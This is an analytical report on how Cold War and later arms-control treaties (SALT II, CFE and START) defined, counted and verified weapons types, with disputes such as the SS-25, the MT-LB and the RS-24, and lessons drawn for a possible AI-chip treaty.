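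American estimates of Soviet weapons sometimes contained errors of this size. Arkin and colleagues report that in 1985 US intelligence cut its estimate of the Backfire bomber's range by about a third and concluded that the SS-19 was considerably less accurate than it had thought. Range and accuracy are different quantities from throw-weight, and the Soviet claim could be correct only if the Americans had made two errors in opposite directions. But the SS-13 was an old missile, and the Americans presumably had to estimate its throw-weight from whatever they had recorded of tests many years earlier.

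The definition of throw-weight was another possible source of disagreement. SALT II's short list of what counted as throw-weight did not mention, for example, the protective cover over the re-entry vehicles. START later defined the term in more detail and excluded this cover at Soviet insistence, according to a treaty analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

Another SALT II rule covered existing types of missile with a single re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it. The re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the missile would not have spare capacity that its owner could later fill with more warheads. The presidential directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985) stated that the SS-25 would break this rule even if it were only a modernisation of an existing type. This charge also depended on American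 weight estimates.

The White House directive cited "convincing evidence" from two years of Soviet testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the SS-25 an "unquestionable violation" in October 1985. Gertz (1986), in a newspaper account of a secret US report, wrote that more than 20 flight tests had shown the SS-25 to be a completely different missile from the SS-13. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the charges in that winter's compliance report as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

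Outside the government, the Federation of American Scientists, a group that favoured arms control, argued that the treaty's wording was ambiguous and the American evidence inconclusive, so few if any of the alleged violations could be proved. It added that Moscow would gain at most a few years' head start on a second missile, since the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985. The second argument was reasonable as a judgement of military danger, but it did not show that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13.

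Washington probably had the better case. A gap of 50 per cent leaves a lot of room for error, and Moscow could have published the two weights but chose not to. But a probable violation is a poor basis for accusing another state of cheating, and the parties could have avoided the problem in 1979 by writing the SS-13's throw-weight into the treaty. A chip treaty that used a percentage margin to separate variants from new types would also need to state the old chip's figures.

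### Encrypted test data

The best evidence on a missile's weight came from its telemetry, the measurements that a test missile radios to the ground. The Washington Post describes 40 to 60 channels of performance data. Each side listened to the other's telemetry, which was one of the United States' few sources of detailed information on Soviet missiles.

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union encrypted some of these channels. American officials wanted to stop this but did not want to reveal how much they could intercept, and for several years their negotiators were forbidden to mention telemetry. Eventually a Soviet negotiator brought it up. The United States did not ask for a complete ban because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The treaty let each side encrypt its test data except where this impeded verification.

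The parties set no threshold for the exception, and they did not list the channels that had to stay open or the quantities the other side was entitled to measure. Officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations conceded that applying the rule was a judgement call. The Soviet government maintained that it encrypted no more than the treaty allowed.

Soviet encryption of missile telemetry reportedly increased sharply around 1981. Earle thought this happened because the United States had made clear it would not ratify the treaty. US officials said encryption was most extensive on the SS-25, the missile whose weight was in dispute. A later directive, printed in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, described Soviet telemetry encryption in general as almost total.

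The two American complaints were in some tension. If the Soviet Union was hiding the data needed to check the SS-25's weight, the United States could not be entirely sure what that weight was. Analysts also calculated weights by observing the missiles in flight, which partly resolves the problem. Still, open telemetry would have helped with only half of the comparison, because data on the SS-25 could not correct an old estimate for the SS-13.

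### How the dispute ended

The treaty referred compliance questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private and had no power to decide who was right. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder.

The commission still exchanged information. In April 1985, according to Arkin and colleagues, the Soviet delegation told it that 18 SS-25s were entering service and that 20 older missiles were being removed. The older missiles were SS-11s, not the SS-13s that the SS-25 supposedly modernised. The Soviet Union was keeping to the limits on numbers but, in the American view, breaking the limit on types. It had deployed 45 SS-25s by the end of 1985, and Weinberger put the number at 72 the following June.

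The treaty's legal standing was also weak. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 227* records that President Reagan decided in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. When the White House judged Soviet encryption, it therefore treated the treaty as a legal obligation before 1981 and as only a political commitment since 1982. Because the SS-25 first flew in 1983, the White House accused Moscow of breaking only a political commitment with that missile.

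On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II, and gave Soviet violations as the main reason. The commission held a special session in July at Moscow's request, without result. That autumn the US Air Force equipped its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles. In *Nuclear weapons*, the corresponding chapter of the 1987 yearbook, Norris, Cochran and colleagues list 1,190 American multiple-warhead missiles at about that time. The 131 bombers brought the total to 1,321, one more than the treaty allowed.

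Accounts of the breach differ on when the bomber began to count. The Reagan administration dated the breach to 28 November, when the bomber joined its unit. Norris and colleagues date it to 12 November, when the aircraft left its hangar in San Antonio. The earlier date fits the treaty, which counted a converted bomber as soon as it left the workshop.

On 5 December the Soviet Union announced that it would keep to the limits "for the time being" but now had every reason to consider itself free of them. It kept the SS-25, and the two governments never agreed on whether the missile was a new type. A report to Congress in March 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, still listed the missile as a violation.

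Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, includes the SS-25 among the most clear-cut violations in that report, although he criticises the report for poor scholarship. He also writes that in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, partly because analysts had not allowed properly for the difference in rock between the Soviet and American test sites. The United States withdrew that charge in 1990, after American instruments had measured an explosion at the Soviet site in 1988.

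## Equipment lists and equal counting in the CFE Treaty, 1990 to 2023

In the SS-25 dispute, the two sides argued about weights they had estimated but never exchanged. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) left much less to estimate. Sixteen NATO countries and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990 to limit their non-nuclear weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. They named the models that counted, and each item of a named model counted as one, whatever its age or quality.

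### Five categories and two equal blocs

The treaty limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), gave each bloc the same ceilings. It also limited any one country to roughly a third of the two blocs' combined limit.

| | Each bloc | Of which in active units | Any one country |
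|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

Each category had its own ceiling, so the negotiators did not have to agree how many artillery pieces equalled one helicopter. They did allow roughly for differences in quality among armoured combat vehicles. Each bloc could have up to 30,000 of these. At most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles, which carry a cannon as well as troops, or "heavy armament combat vehicles", which have a gun of at least 75 millimetres. At most 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles. At least 12,000 of the 30,000 places were therefore open only to armoured personnel carriers, which usually have nothing bigger than a machine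 gun.

To reach equal ceilings, the two sides had to make cuts of very different sizes. The Warsaw Pact would have to destroy over 34,600 weapons, more than 30 per cent of its stock, according to calculations in a paper on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

### What made a vehicle a tank

The treaty defined a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres with a 360-degree traverse. Any wheeled vehicle that entered service later would also count if it met the other criteria. Unladen weight excluded fuel, ammunition, tools, removable reactive armour, and the crew and their kit. Standard displacement, the measure used in the earlier naval treaties, excluded fuel but included the crew and ammunition.

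The 16.5-tonne threshold for tanks was a compromise, reached in June 1990, more than a year into the talks. NATO first proposed 26 tonnes and then 20, while the East wanted to include anything over 16, according to a US Senate report excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. According to the report, the definition of each category was a critical factor in how much each side had to cut. A higher threshold would also have let a country build light tanks outside the tank limit. For example, an 18-tonne vehicle with a 90-millimetre gun counts as a tank under a 16.5-tonne threshold but not under a 20-tonne one.

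A vehicle too light to count as a battle tank was normally still counted, as a heavy armament combat vehicle, if it weighed at least 6 tonnes and had a gun of 75 millimetres or more. The parties put the Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank of about 14 tonnes, in this category. A chip treaty with a minimum speed could copy this by creating a second category, with its own ceiling, for chips just under the minimum.

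### The type lists

The treaty's Protocol on Existing Types listed the models in each category. Its tank list has two columns, which match the two alliances although they aren't labelled that way. The NATO column includes the American M-1 and the German Leopard 2. It also includes the Soviet T-54, T-55 and T-72, because Germany had acquired East Germany's tanks on unification, the month before the treaty was signed. The eastern column runs from the T-34 of the Second World War to the T-80.

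Each entry covered all models and versions of the type. The US government's commentary on the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, calls this the "type rule". For example, the single entry "M-60" covered the M60A1, the M60A1 RISE/Passive and the M60A3. The rule kept the lists short and prevented states from removing a tank from the count by giving it a new suffix. Under the same rule, the SXM, NVL and PCIe versions of the H100 would be a single entry.

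Armoured personnel carriers needed an exception because armies build command posts, radio vehicles and repair vehicles on the same chassis. The treaty called such a vehicle a "look-alike" and did not count it, provided that it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry an infantry squad. The exemption covered only versions named in the protocol. For example, the protocol exempted the BTR-40 CP, but according to the US commentary, every other version of the Soviet BTR-40 counted, even if it could not serve as a personnel carrier. The lists contain well over a hundred look-alike versions. Owners had to declare their look-alikes and supply photographs of their interiors.

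The treaty let a country remove up to 550 armed training aircraft from its count by disarming them, which meant taking out the weapon mounts, aiming equipment and weapon controls and removing or cutting the wiring. Other countries could inspect the result, and the aircraft stopped counting if no party raised a doubt within 30 days. Only seven models qualified, all Soviet designs, and the parties could not add to the list. SALT II had no such procedure for the Soviet Union's converted Bison tankers.

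### Adding a new model

When a country brought a new type, or a new version of an existing one, into service in the treaty area, it had to notify all the other parties and send them photographs and a few technical details. The Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee, had to start updating the lists within 60 days. It decided by consensus, so any country could block an entry. Updates did not count as amendments to the treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them.

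The power to block posed limited danger because the ceilings applied to every tank that met the definition. A new tank presumably counted even while the committee argued about the list, and a new version of a listed type counted automatically. Delay therefore mainly hurt a country that wanted an exemption for a new look-alike, which gave that country a reason to supply convincing evidence.

Under the CFE Treaty, however, a rival might learn officially about a new tank only when the first units received it, whereas the naval treaty of 1936 required governments to give details of a ship four months before they started building it. According to the US commentary, countries also did not have to report new models that they deployed only outside the treaty area.

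### The case for and against equal counting

A T-55, designed in the 1950s, and a new M1 each used up one place under the tank ceiling. So did a T-34.

This made inspection fairly simple. An inspector had to recognise and count tanks, but did not need to know how thick their armour was or how well they could aim at night. Governments could also agree on the number of T-80s while disagreeing about how good the tank was. The parties therefore exchanged few technical details. For a tank, they gave the type, national name, gun calibre and unladen weight, and for a combat aircraft, only the type and name. The protocol made each country responsible for its own data, and accepting the lists did not commit the others to accepting the data behind them.

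One objection to equal counting is that it rewards a country for replacing old equipment with better equipment. A country above its ceiling will scrap its worst tanks first, and one at its ceiling can improve its army only by replacing what it has. After 1990, NATO members with too many modern tanks in central Europe passed some of them on a large scale to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which destroyed older tanks in their place. NATO met its limits, and the average quality of its tanks rose.

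This incentive mattered less in the CFE Treaty than it would in a chip treaty. The CFE Treaty's stated aim was to remove the means for a surprise attack and a large offensive, and the number of tanks near a border is a reasonable guide to whether a state has those means. Tanks are also replaced slowly, because a modern one costs millions of dollars, and they improve much more slowly than AI chips.

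### Weapon scores and armoured division equivalents

American analysts counted some tanks for more than others in their own studies of the European balance. In the 1970s the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency developed a scoring system that the Pentagon and outside researchers used for years. It gave each weapon an index of effectiveness relative to a standard weapon of the same kind, which scored 1. For a tank, the index combined firepower, mobility and protection. The analysts then weighted each kind of weapon, based largely on the judgement of military experts, so that tanks and guns could be compared.

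To score a division, they multiplied the number of each type of weapon by its index and its category's weight, then added up the results. To express this total in armoured division equivalents, they divided it by the score of a standard American armoured division. The figures below are invented, and a real calculation had more categories.

| | Category weight | Standard division | Older division |
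|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 100 | 300 × 1.2 | 300 × 0.6 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 70 | 250 × 1.0 | 200 × 0.8 |
| Artillery | 90 | 100 × 1.0 | 120 × 0.9 |
| Number of weapons | | 650 | 620 |
| Weighted score | | 62,500 | 38,920 |
| Armoured division equivalents | | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The older division has 95 per cent as many weapons as the standard one, but 62 per cent of its strength by score. If it swapped its 300 tanks for modern ones, its score would rise to 0.91 while its weapon count would stay at 620.

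The scores were a better guide to strength than a plain count, but they relied heavily on opinion. If a panel raised the older tank's rating from 0.6 to 0.7, the division's score would rise from 0.62 to 0.67, and an army with 50 such divisions would gain the equivalent of 2.4 standard divisions without buying anything. A tank's value also depends on whether its army is attacking or defending, and on the terrain, the crew and the supply of fuel.

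The treaty does not explain why the parties did without scores, but several reasons seem likely. Earlier talks on troop cuts in central Europe had lasted 16 years without agreement, and according to the Senate report, the main obstacle was a dispute over how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there. Governments that could not agree on a number of soldiers were unlikely to agree on a score for the T-72 tank. Each side would also have had to argue for low scores for its own weapons and high scores for the other's, and to support this with secret test results or intelligence. A single total would also have allowed a country to give up artillery and buy more tanks, which a treaty against surprise attack was supposed to prevent.

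These objections are weaker for chips, because engineers can measure a chip's speed in a bench test, unlike a tank's fighting value. But they apply again when a rating has to weigh memory against speed.

### Soviet tanks in the navy

The first big dispute was over whose equipment counted. When the parties exchanged figures at the signing, the Soviet Union left out over 6,000 items located in the treaty area. It said they belonged to organisations the treaty did not cover, including the naval infantry (marines), coastal defence units, civil defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the nuclear missiles. Three of the army's motorised rifle divisions had recently moved to the naval infantry and coastal defence. In February 1991 the Soviet Union conceded some of the items but still excluded almost 5,500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis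 of the Statements by the Governments*.

The Soviet legal case was weak. The treaty's counting rule covered all tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the area, with a short list of exceptions, such as items in museums or awaiting export and some of internal security forces' vehicles. Naval infantry was not on the list. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading. Soviet defence minister Dmitriy Yazov maintained that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. A history on the Federation of American Scientists' site records that American negotiator James Woolsey told him the United States would accept this "over my dead body". President Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate.

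The two governments reached a deal in May 1991, when the Soviet chief of staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, brought new proposals to Washington. In its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued in Vienna on 14 June, Moscow made legally binding promises "outside the framework of the Treaty". The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their equipment, but the Soviet Union would hold correspondingly less elsewhere.

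| | Naval infantry | Coastal defence | Extra Soviet cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 120 | 813 | 933 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 753 | 972 | 1,725 |
| Artillery pieces | 234 | 846 | 1,080 |

The rocket forces kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the count, under the exception for internal security. Half of the extra cuts, which for tanks meant 466.5, had to take place in the treaty area. When American lawyers pointed this out, the Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

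Neither side gave up its interpretation of the counting rule. The drafters invented a phrase for the statement, equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", to avoid saying whether the treaty limited the naval infantry's tanks. This was a sensible way to end the dispute, and the other signatories got nearly all the numbers they wanted. But Russia was slow to make the cuts. Boese wrote in 1998, in *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, that Russia, which shared the obligation with Ukraine, had completed over half of them.

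The treaty's exceptions also caused problems. Boese reports that Belarus declared almost 300 tanks as "awaiting export" in 1996 and then exchanged almost 150 of them for tanks in active units. Russia omitted more than 180 armoured vehicles from its 1997 figures by marking them as ambulances, which the treaty exempted. No one could have checked these claims from a list of models, because they concerned what the owner meant to do with the vehicles. A chip treaty that exempted chips awaiting export or intended for hospitals would have the same weakness.

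### The MT-LB

The second dispute was about the MT-LB, a lightly armoured tracked vehicle that can carry troops or tow a gun. Eastern European armies used it as a personnel carrier. The Soviet army used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit, and wanted to leave the vehicle out altogether.

NATO accepted a Soviet compromise that listed the MT-LB as an armoured personnel carrier but a modified version, the MT-LB-AT, as a look-alike. The modification replaced the left-hand seats with ammunition racks welded at six or more points. The Soviet Union then reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs were unmodified. The other 8,900 did not count towards the limit of 20,000 armoured combat vehicles for any one country. They would have used up nearly 45 per cent of it.

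MT-LBs also helped to settle the naval infantry dispute. In 1991 Moscow promised to cut 1,725 extra armoured vehicles. It could meet 753 of those cuts, more than two-fifths, by converting MT-LBs to the exempt version, which involved removing seats and welding in racks.

How much the conversion achieved is debatable. The US commentary on the protocol says the conversion removed the vehicle's capacity to carry troops as effectively as the changes to many NATO look-alikes did. The US analysis of the 1991 statement says only that the conversion reduced the number of troops the vehicle could carry. A workshop could presumably cut the racks out again, but an inspector could open the door and see whether they were there.

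Look-alikes were still in dispute in 2011, when the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* listed undeclared look-alikes in Russia and apparently undeclared variants of the related MT-LBu in Armenia. It also accused Russia of reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later not reporting them at all.

### Why Russia left

Russia stopped observing the treaty on 12 December 2007 and left the Joint Consultative Group in 2015. *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020) treats the 2015 departure as the point when Vladimir Putin abandoned the treaty. The arms-control organisation NTI dates Russia's formal withdrawal to 10 May 2023, when Russia began the process, but the treaty required 150 days' notice and the withdrawal took effect that November. NATO's members then suspended their own participation.

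Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2007 had little or nothing to do with how the treaty counted tanks. In 1999 the parties had signed a revised version at an Istanbul summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) kept the five categories, the definition of a tank and the exceptions to the counting rule almost word for word. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. When Russia suspended the old treaty, it was trying to bring into force the revised one, which had the same rules for counting equipment.

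Russia's complaints were about other things. NTI lists the refusal to ratify, the Baltic states' absence from the treaty and planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania. The Hudson Institute reports that the Russian official Anatoly Antonov particularly objected to the limits on moving forces within Russia's borders.

A different counting rule did play a part. The 1990 treaty fixed the list of countries in each of the two blocs. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the eastern ceiling, so the alliance could hold more than 20,000 tanks without breaking the treaty. The revised version would have replaced the bloc ceilings with a separate ceiling for each country. In 2007 Russia also demanded lower limits for NATO to compensate for the alliance's growth, but did not get them.

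## Warheads attributed by missile type under START, and New START's change of rule, 1991 to 2026

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Under START, one missile could count as ten warheads and another as one. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty while NATO and the Warsaw Pact were agreeing to count every tank as one. START took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009.

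The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, published by the U.S. Department of State, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 4,900 of the warheads on missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a US government commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a "warhead" in these limits as a unit of account. The treaty used "re-entry vehicle" for the physical object. The two sides counted every deployed missile as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type, and every deployed launcher as containing a missile, even if it was empty.

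### The agreed numbers

The table shows the main types in September 1990, with launchers and totals from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

| Missile type | Based on | Launchers | Warheads attributed to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II (US) | land | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Minuteman III (US) | land | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| MX (US) | land | 50 | 10 | 500 |
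| Poseidon (US) | submarines | 192 | 10 | 1,920 |
| Trident I (US) | submarines | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Trident II (US) | submarines | 96 | 8 | 768 |
| SS-11 (USSR) | land | 326 | 1 | 326 |
| SS-18 (USSR) | land | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 (USSR) | land | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| SS-24 (USSR) | land | 89 | 10 | 890 |
| SS-25 (USSR) | land | 288 | 1 | 288 |
| SS-N-18 (USSR) | submarines | 224 | 3 | 672 |
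| SS-N-20 (USSR) | submarines | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| SS-N-23 (USSR) | submarines | 112 | 4 | 448 |

The American missile total was

(450 × 1) + (500 × 3) + (50 × 10) + (192 × 10) + (384 × 8) + (96 × 8) = 8,210.

Bombers, which had their own counting rules, added 2,353 warheads and brought the American total to 10,563. The Soviet total was 10,271, including bombers and five other missile types. Each side therefore had to cut a little over two-fifths of its attributed warheads to reach 6,000.

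The two governments negotiated these numbers rather than taking them directly from test records, and had settled nearly all of them at a summit in December 1987. The United States had flown the Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles and the Poseidon with 14, but START attributed only three and ten warheads to them, respectively. Counting both types at their tested maximums would have added 2,768 warheads to the American total. In return for the lower numbers, neither side could build, test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to its type, or raise that number later.

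The warhead numbers and throw-weights of existing missile types also had the legal status of "agreed" data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. Most other data, such as how many missiles a side had and where, were only declared, so the other side could still challenge them. A chip treaty could likewise have both sides agree on each chip's rating, while each side declares the size of its own stock.

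START also capped the combined throw-weight, or payload, of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes. The United States was already below this, at 2,361 tonnes. The Soviet Union had 6,626 tonnes and had to cut 46 per cent.

### New missile types and the 40 per cent floor

The 1991 START treaty had a formula for new missile types, since no number could be negotiated for a missile that did not exist yet. Each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested that type. Simulated releases were included, so if a missile released four re-entry vehicles in a test and then went through the motions of releasing three more, the test counted as seven.

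On its own, this rule would have let a country build a missile that could carry eight warheads, test it with two and add the other six in a crisis. The treaty therefore set a minimum for most new types:

floor = 40 per cent of the throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the type,

rounded down to a whole number. The US commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty per cent of 1,100 is 440, and 440 ÷ 100 is 4.4, so the floor is four. If the owner had tested the missile with only two re-entry vehicles, each one would still count as four warheads. If the owner had tested it with six, each would count as six.

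The floor also applied to new missiles with a single re-entry vehicle. If the missile in the example carried a 250-kilogram vehicle, the result would be 1.76 and the missile would count as one warhead. With a 150-kilogram vehicle, the result would be 2.93 and the missile would count as two, even though it had never carried more than one. An owner who wanted the lowest rating had to use much of the throw-weight on a heavy warhead.

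The 40 per cent figure came from the Soviet Union. According to the commentary, modern missiles use roughly half of their throw-weight for re-entry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the mechanism that releases the vehicles. At 50 per cent, the floor in the first example would have been five. But some less efficient Soviet designs might have used less than half, and the Soviet Union wanted to ensure that no missile counted for more warheads than it could carry. A formula lenient enough for the least efficient design underrates the most efficient ones, so a missile with room for five warheads could count as four.

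The treaty left the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to decide whether the floor applied to a new missile whose front end had a fundamentally new design. Until it decided, the missile counted at its tested maximum, so delay could only help the owner. The treaty limited this risk by allowing each side no more than two such types.

The treaty's wording was also slightly imprecise. It defined the floor as the nearest whole number "smaller than" the result of the division. If that is read literally, a result of exactly four gives a floor of three, while ordinary rounding down gives four. The difference doesn't arise in the commentary's example, where 4.4 becomes four either way.

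### Throw-weight and the first seven flights

The floor depended on throw-weight, so the two sides also needed a rule for measuring it. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* used the greatest throw-weight a type demonstrated in flight tests. For a new type, the figure could not be less than the weight the missile could theoretically carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres for a submarine missile. The owner calculated this minimum but had to assume, for example, that every stage was full of fuel and that the Earth was a non-rotating sphere. Without the minimum, an owner could have kept the figure low by never testing the missile with a full load.

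The protocol normally ignored a new type's first seven flights. One of them counted only if its throw-weight exceeded the highest from later flights by more than 20 per cent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. Suppose the highest throw-weight after the seventh flight is 1,100 kilograms. Twenty per cent of that is 220 kilograms, which is less than 250, so the threshold is 1,320. If the heaviest early flight carried 1,300 kilograms, it is ignored and the missile's throw-weight stays at 1,100, but if it carried 1,350, the throw-weight becomes 1,350. If each re-entry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms, that increase raises the floor from four warheads to five.

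The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that designs often change early in a test programme. The Soviet Union did not want a missile counted at a weight the finished version might be unable to carry. Early Soviet test missiles also carried extra measuring equipment and flew shorter distances, which made their payloads unusually heavy. The 20 per cent limit presumably prevented a country from using its seven exempt flights to practise with a much heavier load.

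If the two sides disagreed about a new type's throw-weight, the owner's figure stood until the joint commission settled the dispute, so the disagreement could not delay deployment. But this also gave the owner little reason to resolve it quickly.

Before the treaty was signed, the two sides disagreed over whether a throw-weight rule applied to the SS-N-23, a Soviet submarine missile. The protocol included the weight of a missile's final rocket stage in its throw-weight if that stage released the re-entry vehicles itself. American negotiators had understood that the SS-N-23 was the only such missile, but late in the talks the Soviet side said it had none. The United States still believed the rule applied to the SS-N-23, but it accepted the Soviet figure and reserved the right to contest the figure for any later missile of similar design. Rival states could likewise accept a number for one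 disputed chip model without accepting the method behind it.

### What counted as a new type under START

Under SALT II, each side could have only one new type of land-based missile, so Moscow wanted the SS-25 to pass as an old one. START had no such limit, but it did ban raising the warhead number of an existing type. A country that wanted to put more warheads on a missile now had a reason to call it new. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the definition was meant to require a significant engineering effort before a missile could qualify. A missile had to differ from each earlier type in at least one of these respects:

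- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage
- launch weight, by at least 10 per cent
- length without the front section, by at least 10 per cent
- length of the first stage, by at least 10 per cent
- diameter of the first stage, by at least 5 per cent
- throw-weight, by an increase of at least 21 per cent, together with a change of at least 5 per cent in the length of the first stage

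A missile could differ from one earlier type in its propellant and from another in its diameter. But if its owner relied on throw-weight, the increase in throw-weight and the change in length both had to be measured against the same earlier type. If the owner relied on launch weight, the other side could check the difference by weighing the old and new missiles or by another agreed method.

Most of START's margins were wider than SALT II's 5 per cent, but its margin for diameter was also 5 per cent. START's data also included the dimensions and throw-weights of existing types, which SALT II had not recorded. Each side could check many of the dimensions at exhibitions of the other's missiles.

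A new missile type did not need a warhead number while it was a "prototype". It remained one until its owner had tested it more than 20 times, deployed a launcher for it or given it a warhead number. This let a country change or cancel a design before it counted towards any limit.

### The RS-24

On 29 May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile that carried several warheads. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), an article on a specialist website, reported that it was a Topol-M with a new front end. The Topol-M had one warhead, and Russia had declared it as a variant of the Topol, which Americans called the SS-25. Under START, Russia therefore could not put more warheads on the Topol-M unless the RS-24 was a new type.

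The Topol-M itself had stayed just inside the limits for a variant. The throw-weights in the table are those implied by the article's calculations.

| | Topol | Topol-M | Difference | Needed for a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3% | 10% |
| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −7% | 10%, or 5% with more throw-weight |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3% | 5% |
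| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +5% | 10% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | about 1,200 kg | +20% | 21% |

According to the article, the negotiators deliberately wrote the definition so that the Topol-M could pass as a variant of the Topol, although it was really a different missile.

The same near miss gave Russia a way to present the RS-24 as new. Its first stage was already more than 5 per cent shorter than the Topol's, so it needed a throw-weight of only 1,210 kilograms, less than 1 per cent above the Topol-M's, to reach the 21 per cent margin. Russia could also delay declaring the throw-weight by calling the RS-24 a prototype until START expired in December 2009.

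The objection was that all this depended on comparing the RS-24 with the Topol, when the RS-24 was apparently the same size and weight as the Topol-M. Compared with the Topol-M, its first stage had not changed in length, so no increase in throw-weight could make it count as a new type. The article concludes that on this reading the RS-24 was most likely a violation already, and that withholding its throw-weight would not have helped.

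Russia had the better argument on the wording, because the definition compared a missile with earlier types and the Topol-M was officially only a variant. But the result defeated the purpose of the definition. Russia had raised the throw-weight by 20 per cent while the missile still counted as the old type, and could then claim a new type after a further increase of less than 1 per cent. A chip maker could do much the same with two successive upgrades if a treaty compared every chip only with the original model. If the treaty instead compared each chip with the latest variant, small upgrades could add up to a much faster chip that never became a new type.

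The United States apparently did not challenge the RS-24. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* suggested that Washington probably accepted the prototype explanation, which was not surprising because it did not intend to extend START. The treaty had expired by the time Russia began deploying the missile, also known as the Yars, in 2010. Davydov, who gives that date, likewise describes the missile as a version of the Topol-M with multiple warheads.

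### Why bombers counted for less than they carried

START's numbers for missiles were meant to be close to what the missiles carried. Its numbers for bombers were deliberately too low. A bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as follows:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads attributed to each bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Number of bombers that could count at this rate | 150 | 180 |
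| Most cruise missiles allowed on each bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Largest possible undercount | 1,500 | 1,440 |

Bombers without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead each, however many nuclear bombs and short-range missiles they carried.

The United States had pushed for the bomber discount. *New START* (Pifer 2010) explains that American officials considered bombers less dangerous than missiles because they are slower, can be recalled, and must get past air defences, which the treaty did not limit. The discount also suited American forces, since bombers accounted for 22 per cent of attributed American warheads in 1990 but only 8 per cent of Soviet ones.

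To ease Soviet concerns about the undercount, the United States agreed that each of its cruise-missile bombers above the first 150 would count as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. The same rule applied to Soviet bombers above the first 180. Under these limits the two sides could have almost the same number of uncounted warheads, but the Soviet Union had only 99 such bombers in 1990, so its undercount could not exceed 792.

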